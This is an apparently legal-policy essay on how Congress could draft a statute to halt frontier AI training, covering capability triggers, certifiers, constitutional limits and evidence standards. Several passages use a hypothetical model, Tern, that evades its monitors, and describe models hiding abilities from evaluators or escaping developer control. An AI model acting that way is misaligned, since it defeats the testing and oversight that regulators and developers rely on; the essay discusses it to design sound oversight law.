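METR measures AI progress by "time horizon," the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

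If Congress had decided that month to make a halt available once a model reached a 40-hour horizon, a model would have reached it in about two months at METR's rate, before most bills leave committee. Choosing 400 hours instead would add only another year, because a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten each year. The trend may not continue, but a fixed number would be a poor choice of trigger even if progress slowed by half.

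Tests can also become less useful as models improve. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Comparing models with human working time requires people to do the same tasks, and a 270-hour task would take one person nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Research also involves judgments, such as which question to pursue, that have no answer key. A statute that named a particular test could therefore become useless just as the capability the test was meant to detect arrived.

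A law can describe the triggering capability in words and leave the tests to regulations. Congress might define the trigger as a model's ability to do most of the work of frontier AI researchers with little human direction. An agency would then publish the tests that count as evidence of that ability and replace them when they no longer measured it well.

The bills allow some updating of this kind, but only for coverage. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to review its computing threshold at least every two years, and a change cannot take effect until 180 days after publication. At the growth rate METR currently reports, AI time horizons would more than triple in 180 days and grow about a hundredfold in two years.

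The bill also lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. They must take account of advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency," but better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing, which is a reason to *lower* the threshold. The restriction presumably reassures smaller companies that the law will not expand to cover them, but it could also leave the law unable to cover the models it was written for. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must revise the definitions of covered companies and technology every year and can broaden or narrow them, though the list of covered incidents stays fixed.

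For a capability trigger, a review every six months would be more realistic, with the agency allowed to tighten or loosen the test. An urgent change could take effect at once and lapse after a few months unless the agency completed the ordinary public comment process. The old test should stay in force until the agency replaces it, so that a missed deadline does not make the whole statute inoperative.

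### Secret thresholds

Officials have two reasons to keep a capability threshold secret. A developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to fail them, and a detailed test of whether a model can help build biological weapons could itself help someone build them.

The current administration withholds far more than test questions. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that, as of early November, officials were refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check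 what standard the government applies, or whether it applies the same one to every company.

Secrecy might be tolerable if companies could freely ignore the scheme, but Commerce has hinted that it could act against those that do. If Congress based a halt statute on a similar unpublished threshold, developers could not tell when they were approaching it, and a company that the Secretary disliked could not show that a rival had crossed it without consequences.

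The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in its text, so the legal standard is public. But the Secretary of Commerce has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published its methods, which gives it a reason not to publish them. Congress should require Commerce to publish its methods by a fixed date and allow it to keep only the test items secret. Independent experts with security clearances could inspect those items.

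### Laws that wait for a fact

American courts have long accepted contingent legislation, meaning statutes that lie dormant until an official certifies a fact. The earliest Supreme Court case on such legislation involved a law similar to a dormant halt statute, triggered by events abroad.

In 1809 Congress banned imports from Britain and France, which were both interfering with American shipping. The ban expired on May 1, 1810, the same day Congress passed an act that could bring it back. If either country stopped violating America's neutral trade before March 3, 1811, the President was to proclaim it. If the other country did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against that country. On November 2, 1810, President Madison proclaimed that France had complied, and the ban on British goods returned on February 2, 1811.

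The *Aurora* sailed from Liverpool in December, and officials in New Orleans seized its cargo in February. In *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813), the claimant's lawyer argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The government's lawyer answered that Congress had only specified what evidence would prove the fact on which its law depended. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure because it saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally."

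The claimant also complained that nobody leaving Liverpool in December could have known whether the ban would return. A developer halfway through a months-long training run would have a similar grievance. This is a good reason to give companies a timetable for winding down, which orders under the FRONTIER Act must include.

The 1809 act let the President announce that trade could resume, but it had no clause for stopping trade again. Madison lifted the original ban on Britain that April because of a diplomatic arrangement, which the British government then disavowed. He tried to restore the ban by proclamation in August, but in *The Orono* (1812) a federal circuit court in Massachusetts held that the proclamation had no legal effect. If Congress ties a halt to foreign conduct, it should say what the President can do when a country that promised to stop turns out to have continued.

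Later cases allowed triggers that require more judgment. The Tariff Act of 1890 told the President to suspend the duty-free import of certain goods from countries whose own duties he considered "reciprocally unequal and unjust." Importers sued to recover duties they had paid, and the Supreme Court rejected their challenge to the act in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Government Publishing Office's *Constitution Annotated* (2017) explains that the Court stressed that Congress had fixed the replacement duties in advance and left the President no discretion except over how long the suspension lasted. That understates the President's role, because he had to judge whether a foreign tariff was unjust. Deciding whether there is a "material risk" requires no more judgment than that.

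### How much guidance a trigger must give

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over lawmaking power without giving the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court set this modern test in *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), a case about a law that let the President adjust tariffs to offset differences between American and foreign production costs.

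A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both in 1935. One of those cases, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, is a useful warning for a halt statute because the law at issue granted a power to stop something. It authorized the President to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas. According to the *Constitution Annotated*, Congress gave no guidance on when to use the power and required no finding first, and the President's order contained no explanation that a court could test.

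The government had also failed to publish its orders properly, and many observers thought this influenced the justices. Congress responded with the Federal Register Act, which requires publication of executive orders and agency regulations. This history strengthens the objection to secret thresholds.

Since then, the Court has accepted standards as general as "just and reasonable" and "public interest." Most recently, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold the fees that phone companies pay to subsidize service for rural and poor customers. Writing for the Court, Justice Kagan looked for a general policy, boundaries on the agency's authority, and standards clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed them. Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole national economy than when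 it concerns a narrow technical matter.

The challengers in that case wanted a numerical cap on the fees. The Court replied that a number isn't required and does little by itself, since a law that let the agency collect up to $5 trillion would meet the demand without limiting the agency. A halt statute therefore doesn't need a figure such as 50 deaths to be constitutional, though a figure makes the Secretary's decision easier to check. The Court also accepted Congress's instruction that the agency update the subsidized services as technology changed, because the purposes and criteria stayed the same. That supports a capability trigger whose description is fixed in the statute but whose tests can change.

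Three versions of a trigger show roughly where the line falls:

- "The President may suspend the training of AI models." This repeats the defect in *Panama Refining*, because it has no condition and requires no finding.
- "The President may suspend training upon finding that suspension is in the public interest." This might survive if the rest of the statute made clear which dangers Congress had in mind, since courts read "public interest" in light of a law's purposes. For a halt on the whole industry, it would be a gamble.
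- "The Secretary may suspend training upon a written finding that it creates a material risk of more than 50 deaths." This should pass comfortably, as should the triggers in both bills.

Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research* and would enforce limits on delegation more strictly. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even more limited role in national security and foreign policy. That view would help defend a trigger based on Chinese conduct more than one based on an accident in a California data center.

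### Why general emergency words may not be enough

A President who wanted a halt before Congress passed a halt statute might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the President can use IEEPA to regulate, block or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. A government lawyer could argue that an AI model with foreign investors or customers is such property, and that training is a "use" of it.

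In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had relied on his power under the Act to "regulate" importation, but six justices agreed that the word did not include taxing imports. The Act's list of powers does not mention such taxes, and no earlier President had claimed that it authorized them.

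Three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an official who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress. Roberts cited earlier cases in which general wording was not enough, including one in which a power to ensure safe workplaces did not allow a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. The same three justices refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies," and noted that the first IEEPA emergency, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, was still in force more than four decades later. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so this part of the opinion did not have a majority.

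The decision does not rule out a halt under IEEPA. The Court treated tariffs as different in kind from the powers IEEPA lists because tariffs raise revenue. Stopping an activity is much closer to those listed powers, and the Court gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of them. The justices also declined to set the outer limits of the President's power over imports.

The government would still face two serious difficulties. First, IEEPA addresses threats that originate mainly outside the United States, and an American company losing control of its own model is a domestic danger. Second, the power to halt training across a major industry would be new and costly, and Roberts's group of three requires clear statutory language for such powers. The dissenters might not side with the government either, because Kavanaugh's argument for reading such laws broadly concerned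 foreign affairs, and in *Consumers' Research* he accepted the major questions doctrine for domestic policy.

A court could apply the Supreme Court's reasoning against a Secretary of Homeland Security who tried to stop a training run under the Kill Switch Act, because the bill's list of shutdown actions omits training, as IEEPA omits tariffs. The FRONTIER Act is less open to this challenge because it expressly covers "development." Adding "or is being trained" to its definition of a frontier model would remove most of the doubt about first training runs, if Congress also dropped the requirement that the model already be in commercial use.

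## Who certifies that the condition is met

Both House bills let the head of a department decide whether the trigger is met. Congress could choose someone else, but the Constitution rules out some of the most impartial-looking candidates or limits them to giving advice. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Certifier | Speed | Expertise | Incentives | Can it lawfully decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
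| President | Hours | Depends on advisers | Answers to voters, but may protect allies or punish critics | Yes |
| Department head | Days | Has technical staff | Risks dismissal by defying the President | Yes |
| Commission | Weeks | Potentially high | Mixed, if both parties hold seats | Yes, if the President can dismiss its members |
| Expert panel | Days to weeks | Highest | Members may have ties to AI companies | Normally only as an adviser |
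| Court | Weeks | Low, but hears both sides | Judges have secure jobs and may want firm proof | Yes, if the government brings a case |
| Congress | Weeks to months | Depends on witnesses and staff | Answers to voters and donors | Only by passing a law |
| International body | Days to months | Potentially high | Some members may want to slow American companies | Only as an adviser, in practice |

### The President and department heads

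The President could act fastest and can weigh a halt against the government's other work, including any negotiations with China. But company executives and campaign donors would have strong reason to lobby a President who made the decision personally. A presidential finding would also be harder to challenge. Companies usually contest federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Act does not cover the President.

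A department head has staff who can test a model, and may have to defend the finding in court. The Secretary of Commerce oversees the government's center for evaluating AI models, but the department also exists to promote American business, which could make the Secretary slow to stop a leading exporter. Homeland Security has no commercial mission of that kind, but its cybersecurity agency is better placed to investigate a break-in than to judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

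Under the FRONTIER Act, a President who disagreed with the Secretary of Commerce about a halt could not issue or lift the order but could dismiss the Secretary, which would at least make the disagreement public.

The Secretary's duty to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security is a weak check, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. But the Under Secretary would receive the incident reports and the auditors' assessments, and so would probably know more about the danger than anyone else in government. Congress could require the Under Secretary to give advice in writing, and the Secretary to send it to the congressional committees with each order.

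### Commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, a drafter who distrusted both the President and the cabinet could have had an independent commission certify the condition. Congress gave commissioners fixed terms and let the President dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

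The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties," and that the President must be free to dismiss the people who do so.

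A commission that could halt AI work would almost certainly fall under this rule. The powers that Roberts classed as executive include the FTC's ability to make a company obey an order, under threat of penalties, before the case reaches a court, and a halt order works the same way.

Congress could still create a commission and set its voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that would need at least one vote from the minority party. It warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting.

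A President can now dismiss the commission's minority members and leave their seats empty. If the commission cannot act without those members, a President who opposes halts could quickly disable the halt statute.

The ruling leaves more room for bodies that do not give orders. Roberts noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply assist Congress in its own work. Congress would therefore have a reasonable chance of protecting an AI accident board's members from dismissal if the board only investigated and published its findings.

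The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court also did not settle whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head from removal. The Under Secretary for AI Security would probably be one of them. Older cases allowed such protection for some of these officials, but a statute that depended on it would invite a lawsuit.

### The officer Congress could remove

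Congress cannot avoid the President's influence by giving the decision to an officer of its own. It tried this in a law that, much like a dormant halt statute, did nothing until an official certified that a measured condition existed. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set a yearly limit on the federal deficit, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. The President's and Congress's budget offices would estimate the coming year's deficit. If the estimate exceeded the limit by more than a permitted margin, $10 billion in most years, the offices would calculate the necessary cuts, taking half from defense.

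Their report went to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's auditing agency, who reviewed the figures and reached his own conclusions. The President then had to order exactly the cuts the Comptroller General specified. The order took effect unless Congress found other savings first.

The Comptroller General seemed a neutral choice. The President appointed him, with the Senate's consent, for a 15-year term. But Congress could remove him by joint resolution for reasons that included inefficiency and neglect of duty, and could override a presidential veto of that resolution.

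Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the act, sued within hours of its signing. A federal employees' union also sued because the cuts had cost its members a scheduled benefit increase. In July 1986 seven of the nine justices held that the Comptroller General could not perform this role. Chief Justice Burger, writing for five of them, reasoned that an officer will obey whoever can remove him. Since Congress could remove the Comptroller General, it had kept control over how its own law was carried out. This reasoning applied even though Congress had never removed a Comptroller General.

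The Supreme Court rejected the argument by the act's defenders that the Comptroller General's job was mechanical, because he had to interpret the act and "exercise judgment concerning facts" that affected its application. An official who certified an AI danger would do the same, even when applying a published test. Congress therefore could not give the decision to the Comptroller General or to any other officer it can remove.

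Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Marshall, reached the same result for a different reason. He thought that the Comptroller General worked for Congress, and that nobody who works for Congress can make policy that binds the country. He considered the removal power too narrow to make the Comptroller General obedient. On his reasoning, Congress could not have saved the arrangement just by giving up that power.

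### The clause that took over

The defenders also asked the Court to strike down Congress's removal power, which dated from 1921, and leave the budget cuts in place. The Court saw no need to choose between the two, because Congress had foreseen the challenge and written a fallback clause.

Under that clause, the two budget offices sent their report to a special joint committee. The committee had five days to put the cuts before both houses as a joint resolution that members could not amend. The President could order the cuts if the resolution passed and he signed it. The Court suspended its judgment for up to 60 days so that Congress could use this procedure. *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar*, by Comptroller General Bowsher (1986), recounts that Congress approved the 1986 cuts on July 17, ten days after the ruling.

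That was fast for Congress, but it was voting on cuts that officials had already calculated and the President had already ordered. The fallback also meant that the cuts, which had been automatic, now needed a new act of Congress each time.

When Congress restored an automatic trigger in 1987, it gave the decision to the director of the President's budget office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). The director had to give "due regard" to the report from Congress's budget office, use the same technical assumptions and explain any differences. According to the lower court in *Bowsher*, the House had originally wanted the Comptroller General involved because it suspected the President's budget office of bias. Congress thus ended up relying on the office it had tried to avoid, though the director now had to account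 for an independent set of figures.

An AI halt statute could copy both devices. It could require the Secretary to start from an independent body's technical findings and justify any departure from them. If Congress tries an unusual certifier, a fallback clause should name a department head to take over if a court rejects that choice. The clause should also keep existing halt orders in force for a few weeks while that official makes a new finding. Otherwise, a ruling about the certifier's role could lift the halt on a dangerous model.

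### Members of Congress on the board

Congress tried more directly to keep control when it handed Washington's two airports to a regional authority in 1986. It gave a board of nine senators and representatives a veto over the authority's major decisions. The law described the board's members as serving "in their individual capacities" on behalf of airport users.

Opponents of aircraft noise sued after a review board made up of members of Congress let an expansion plan for National Airport go ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court struck down the board in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991) because members of Congress still held the veto, even though they formally served on the board as individuals.

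Congress tried again with a board whose members no longer had to be legislators, though congressional leaders still drew up the lists of candidates. The new board could make recommendations but had no veto. If the authority rejected a recommendation, it had to report to Congress and wait 60 days. A federal appeals court struck down this board as well, in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994). Eight of its nine members were still legislators, and the court considered the power to delay a decision real federal power. Congress abolished the board in 1996.

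A bipartisan panel of legislators therefore could not certify an AI emergency and probably could not delay the Secretary's order either. Congress does have a little room to delay executive action. Under a 1984 law, a losing bidder for a government contract can ask the Comptroller General to review the award, which normally pauses the contract. Two appeals courts upheld the pause because it was limited and officials could override it in urgent cases. The court in *Hechinger* added that an outside bidder, rather than Congress, starts the process. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such pauses.

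### Asking a judge

Federal courts decide only the cases brought to them, so a judge could not monitor AI companies and declare an emergency. But Congress can require a judge to agree before a halt takes effect, as it did for halting strikes in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. When the President believes that a strike would endanger national health or safety, a board of inquiry reports on the facts and the Attorney General can ask a federal court to stop the strike. The judge must independently find that the danger exists. The injunction can last up to 80 days.

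President Eisenhower appointed such a board on October 9, 1959, during a national steel strike. A judge ordered the strikers back to work on October 21, but appeals kept the order from taking effect until the Supreme Court upheld it on November 7. Four weeks is far too long to wait while a model is attacking other companies' computers, but the delay would be tolerable if the Secretary had already stopped the model with a 45-day provisional order and needed the judge only for the final one.

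A judge would know less about AI than almost any other candidate and would depend on the experts each side called. But a federal judge has life tenure and, among the candidates with power to bind a company, is the only one the President cannot dismiss.

### International and private bodies

An international halt agreement would probably create its own technical body. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, shows why that body's decisions may not be able to take effect directly in American law.

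The case concerned the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Wealthy countries had to stop making methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for critical uses that the treaty's members approved at their meetings. In 2004 the members approved an amount for American farmers and agreed on conditions, including that countries should consider existing stockpiles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule allowing some new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the rule allowed more than the members' decisions did.

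The court held that the members' decisions were international political commitments, which American judges could not enforce as law. The Senate had approved the treaty and Congress had passed a statute to carry it out, but neither had voted on what the members agreed in 2004. If those later decisions bound the EPA automatically, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The court avoided those questions by reading the treaty and the statute more narrowly, so it did not rule on whether such a delegation is constitutional. A drafter would still be unwise to make a halt depend on a court upholding one.

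An older limit applies to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for their competitors. But in *Consumers' Research*, it accepted a private company's role in running the telephone subsidy fund. The company projected the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission reviewed the projections and made the final decision.

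Drafters usually solve both problems by separating the warning from the decision. Suppose a treaty's inspection agency concludes that models above a certain size have begun to escape their developers' control. The halt statute could direct the agency's notice to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have ten days to decide whether the American trigger has been met. The Secretary could rely heavily on the agency's evidence, but the halt would rest on the Secretary's own finding. The United States might then fail to act when its treaty partners expected it to, and American negotiators would have to admit that possibility.

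### How split decisions work in practice

At the World Health Organization, a committee of outside experts advises on whether to declare an international health emergency, and the Director-General decides. The committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, to discuss the new coronavirus in China, and its members were split. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. By the time the committee met again on January 30, confirmed cases in China had grown from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700. This time the committee advised a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day.

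The rules had not required the WHO Director-General to wait for the committee's agreement. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although the committee opposed it nine to six. An advisory panel with no power to block a decision can still delay it, because an official who acts against divided experts takes all the blame for a mistake. A halt statute that uses a panel should state that the Secretary can act before the panel meets or when it disagrees. The panel should publish its vote and its reasons, so that no one mistakes a lack of consensus for a finding that the danger is small.

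The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the warning role to private auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Under Secretary. The auditor would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that the risk exists. The bill sets no deadline for making that determination, so an auditor that discovers something alarming can take weeks to decide what it means. The auditor's incentives also conflict. It has a reason to accommodate the developer, which hires it. But the Under Secretary must revoke the auditor's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives the auditor good reason to put its concerns in writing.

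A developer too small for this scheme needs only an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, and the auditor has no duty to refer anything to the Secretary. Halden's auditor would have had to report Tern only if Halden had been one of the biggest companies.

### When the certifier will not act

Once the referral arrives, the FRONTIER Act requires only "consideration" of an emergency order. The Secretary has no deadline and need not reply. The twice-yearly reports to Congress must list the orders the Secretary issued, but not the referrals that didn't lead to one. If the Secretary ignored the warning about Tern, Congress might not find out until something went wrong.

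A duty to decide by a fixed date, and to put any refusal in writing, would help because officials find it easier to ignore a warning than to sign a statement that it is wrong. In Halden's case, if the referral arrived on February 27, 2030, the Secretary might have until March 6 to issue a provisional order or refuse. A refusal would have to give reasons and go to the auditor and the same congressional committees that receive halt orders. The Secretary could keep technical details secret, but not the fact of the refusal.

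Deadlines do not always work, especially against a President. The Global Magnitsky Act of 2016 lets the leaders of certain Senate committees ask the President whether a particular foreigner is responsible for serious human rights abuses, and gives the President 120 days to answer. In October 2018 senators asked who was responsible for the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The deadline passed in February 2019, and the Trump administration said the President had discretion not to respond.

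A department head is easier to hold to a deadline, because a court can order an agency to make an overdue decision. But the court would not normally tell the agency what to decide, and a lawsuit could take longer than the emergency.

For that reason the statute should say what happens if the Secretary stays silent. An automatic halt would be the strongest remedy, but it would in effect let a private auditor stop a company. The government could respond that the Secretary could have prevented the halt by answering, though a court might not agree. Passing the decision to a second official, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security, for the next seven days would be safer. This would deal with the ordinary problem of a department that is slow, distracted or too close to the industry. It would do little against a White House that had decided to ignore the danger, because both officials serve the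 same President.

### One signature or two

Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* also makes the classic argument for putting one person in charge, quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." If the Secretary alone decides, voters and Congress know whom to blame for a needless halt or a preventable disaster. One official can also act overnight, without negotiating the wording of a finding with another department.

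Commerce issued its June 2026 letter to Anthropic without any interagency review, which is the obvious argument for requiring a second signature. Another department might have questioned a rule that covered even Canadians and that the company could obey only by shutting everyone out.

Requiring a second official to approve a halt prevents more unjustified halts but also blocks more justified ones. Suppose that each of two officials would wrongly approve one in five unjustified halts and wrongly reject one in five justified ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree, 4 percent of unjustified halts go ahead, compared with 20 percent under a single official, but 36 percent of justified halts are blocked, up from 20 percent. If either official can act alone, 36 percent of unjustified halts go ahead and 4 percent of justified ones are blocked.

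The two cabinet members' mistakes would be related because both would read the same auditor's report and answer to the same President, so the second signature would prevent fewer bad halts than calculated. It would still catch careless errors, and a President who wanted to punish a company would need two people to cooperate.

It makes sense to let the Secretary of Commerce issue the 45-day provisional order alone, since waiting for a second signature could be disastrous and the order soon expires. A final order would need a second certifier, either another department head or, for more independence, a judge. If the second certifier is a department head, silence should count as agreement, so that only a signed refusal with reasons could block the order.

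## The standard of evidence and review by the courts

The statute should specify how sure officials must be before they sign a halt order, however many must sign. Neither House bill does this well. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security simply "determines" that an incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act names a standard, "adequate evidence," but only for the hearing on a provisional order, and it does not define the phrase. The table lists common standards of evidence from weakest to strongest.

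| Standard | What it requires | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination | A first judgment, perhaps from a single credible report | Provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | An objective basis in credible information | Emergency declarations in Canada |
| Substantial evidence | Enough that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion | Court review of formal agency decisions |
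| More likely than not | A probability above 50 percent | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital |

Canadian judges place "reasonable grounds to believe" above suspicion but below proof that something is more likely than not, according to ACLRC (2024), a civil liberties research centre in Alberta. The substantial evidence standard is harder to rank because it guides judges rather than officials. It lets a judge uphold a finding she would not have made herself.

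These standards set how confident the Secretary of Commerce must be in a fact, which need not be that a disaster will happen. Suppose the Secretary is 90 percent sure that Tern, the invented model from earlier examples, evaded its monitors, and thinks a model that does so has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Because the FRONTIER Act requires only a "material risk," the Secretary could act. If the law required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the Secretary could not. Drafters should therefore say how large the risk must be and, separately, how sure the Secretary must be of the facts behind it.

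### What a judge checks afterwards

The FRONTIER Act lets a court set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," or otherwise unlawful. The judge asks whether the Secretary considered the important evidence and gave a rational explanation, and does not decide afresh whether Tern is dangerous. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and most findings about AI are predictions of that kind.

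Judges defer much less to agencies on the meaning of the law. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it is reasonable. So a judge would decide independently what "imminent" means, but would probably accept a sensible agency forecast about Tern.

Courts can also reject a pretext, though they rarely do. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed it was contrived.

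The Kill Switch Act directs companies' challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington but does not specify a standard of review. The judges would probably apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test, the default for agency decisions.

### How likely the harm must be

A simple calculation gives a starting point for deciding how much risk justifies a halt. Let *C* be the cost of the halt, *p* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the loss that the halt would avert. Halting costs *C* for certain, while carrying on costs *p* × *L* on average. Halting is therefore the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

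*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Anthropic's sales give a rough figure for *C*. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, a 45-day halt would cost it at most about $8.3 billion in sales, and an order covering only one model would cost less.

| Loss averted | Probability needed to justify a $8.3 billion halt |
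|---|---|
| $1 billion | None is high enough, because the halt costs more than the harm |
| $1 trillion | 0.83 percent, or about 1 in 120 |

The $1 billion row corresponds to the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage. The bill's alternative threshold, 50 deaths or serious injuries, has a similar monetary value. The Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so preventing 50 would be worth roughly $700 million. A danger that barely met either threshold would not justify stopping all of Anthropic's sales for 45 days, but it might easily justify blocking one dangerous feature. If blocking the feature cost $10 million and would avert a $1 billion loss, it would be justified when the probability of that loss was above 1 percent.

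The Secretary could issue such a narrow order but would not have to choose it over a broader one. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the standard that auditors apply to the largest developers compares a model's benefits with the probability and size of its risks. Congress should also require the Secretary to choose the least burdensome restriction that would deal with the danger.

Revenue is a crude measure of the loss a halt causes society. It overstates the loss where customers can switch to a rival's model or postpone purchases, and where other companies can use the idle computers. It understates the loss where customers get far more value from a model than they pay for it, or where a sudden stop breaks a hospital's software. It also excludes delayed research and any advantage a foreign competitor gains. Tern earns nothing directly because only its developer's staff use it, but stopping it would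 still cause some loss.

### Why most alarms would be false

Catastrophic dangers are presumably rare, so even a good test will raise many false alarms. Suppose that 1 percent of models will cause a disaster unless somebody stops them. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 models:

- 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are safe, and the test flags 495 of them.

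The test raises 585 alarms, of which 90 (about 15 percent) are correct. A Secretary who had to show that danger was more likely than not could never act on this test alone.

Whether 15 percent is enough depends on the loss a halt would avert. For a $1 trillion loss, 15 percent is far above the 0.83 percent needed. But the 1 percent that applies to every model before testing also exceeds 0.83 percent, so applying that threshold would mean halting the whole industry at once.

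This absurd result comes from assuming that a 45-day halt would certainly prevent the disaster. A halt helps only if somebody uses the time to find and fix the problem. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected loss averted falls to $100 billion, and the probability needed to justify a halt rises to 8.3 percent. A model that had set off the alarm would then have to stop, but an untested one could keep running.

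A further 90 days would cost about $16.6 billion and, with the same chance of success, would need a probability of danger of nearly 17 percent to be justified. The first alarm alone leaves the probability just below that, but officials can run a second test during the first 45 days. If that test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, another alarm raises the probability to about 77 percent, and a clear result lowers it to about 2 percent.

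Nobody knows the real figures, and the errors of two AI tests may well be related, since a model that hides an ability from one evaluator will probably hide it from the next. Still, the example shows why one alarm can justify a short halt without justifying a long one.

### Weak evidence first, stronger evidence later

Federal purchasing rules already exclude contractors in two stages. An agency can suspend a contractor from new government work on "adequate evidence," which the rules define as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. A suspension normally ends after a year if the government has not started legal proceedings. To debar the contractor, usually for up to three years, the agency must generally show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred.

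The FRONTIER Act borrows the phrase "adequate evidence" but not the rest of the scheme. It requires a fuller written finding for a final order but doesn't say how strong the evidence must be. Congress should require the Secretary to show that the facts behind a final order are more likely true than not. When the danger is catastrophic, mistakenly letting a model run is usually worse than mistakenly halting it. A stricter standard, clear and convincing evidence, would make sense if a mistaken halt were several times worse.

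Companies would object that in 45 days a developer could miss a product launch and permanently lose customers to a rival. That risk is a good reason to keep the first order narrow, but gathering stronger evidence before acting would take time that the government might not have.

A more serious objection is that the evidence may not improve. If Tern behaves perfectly whenever anyone tests it, the Secretary may know no more on day 45 than on day one, and a rising standard would release the model because it was good at hiding dangerous behavior. The law can reduce this problem by requiring the developer, which controls the model and its records, to give government testers full access. If the developer refuses, the Secretary should be able to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case. Some doubt will remain even with full access, and Congress has to decide whom it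 should count against. Letting it count against the developer forever would turn a temporary halt into a ban on any model that nobody can prove safe.

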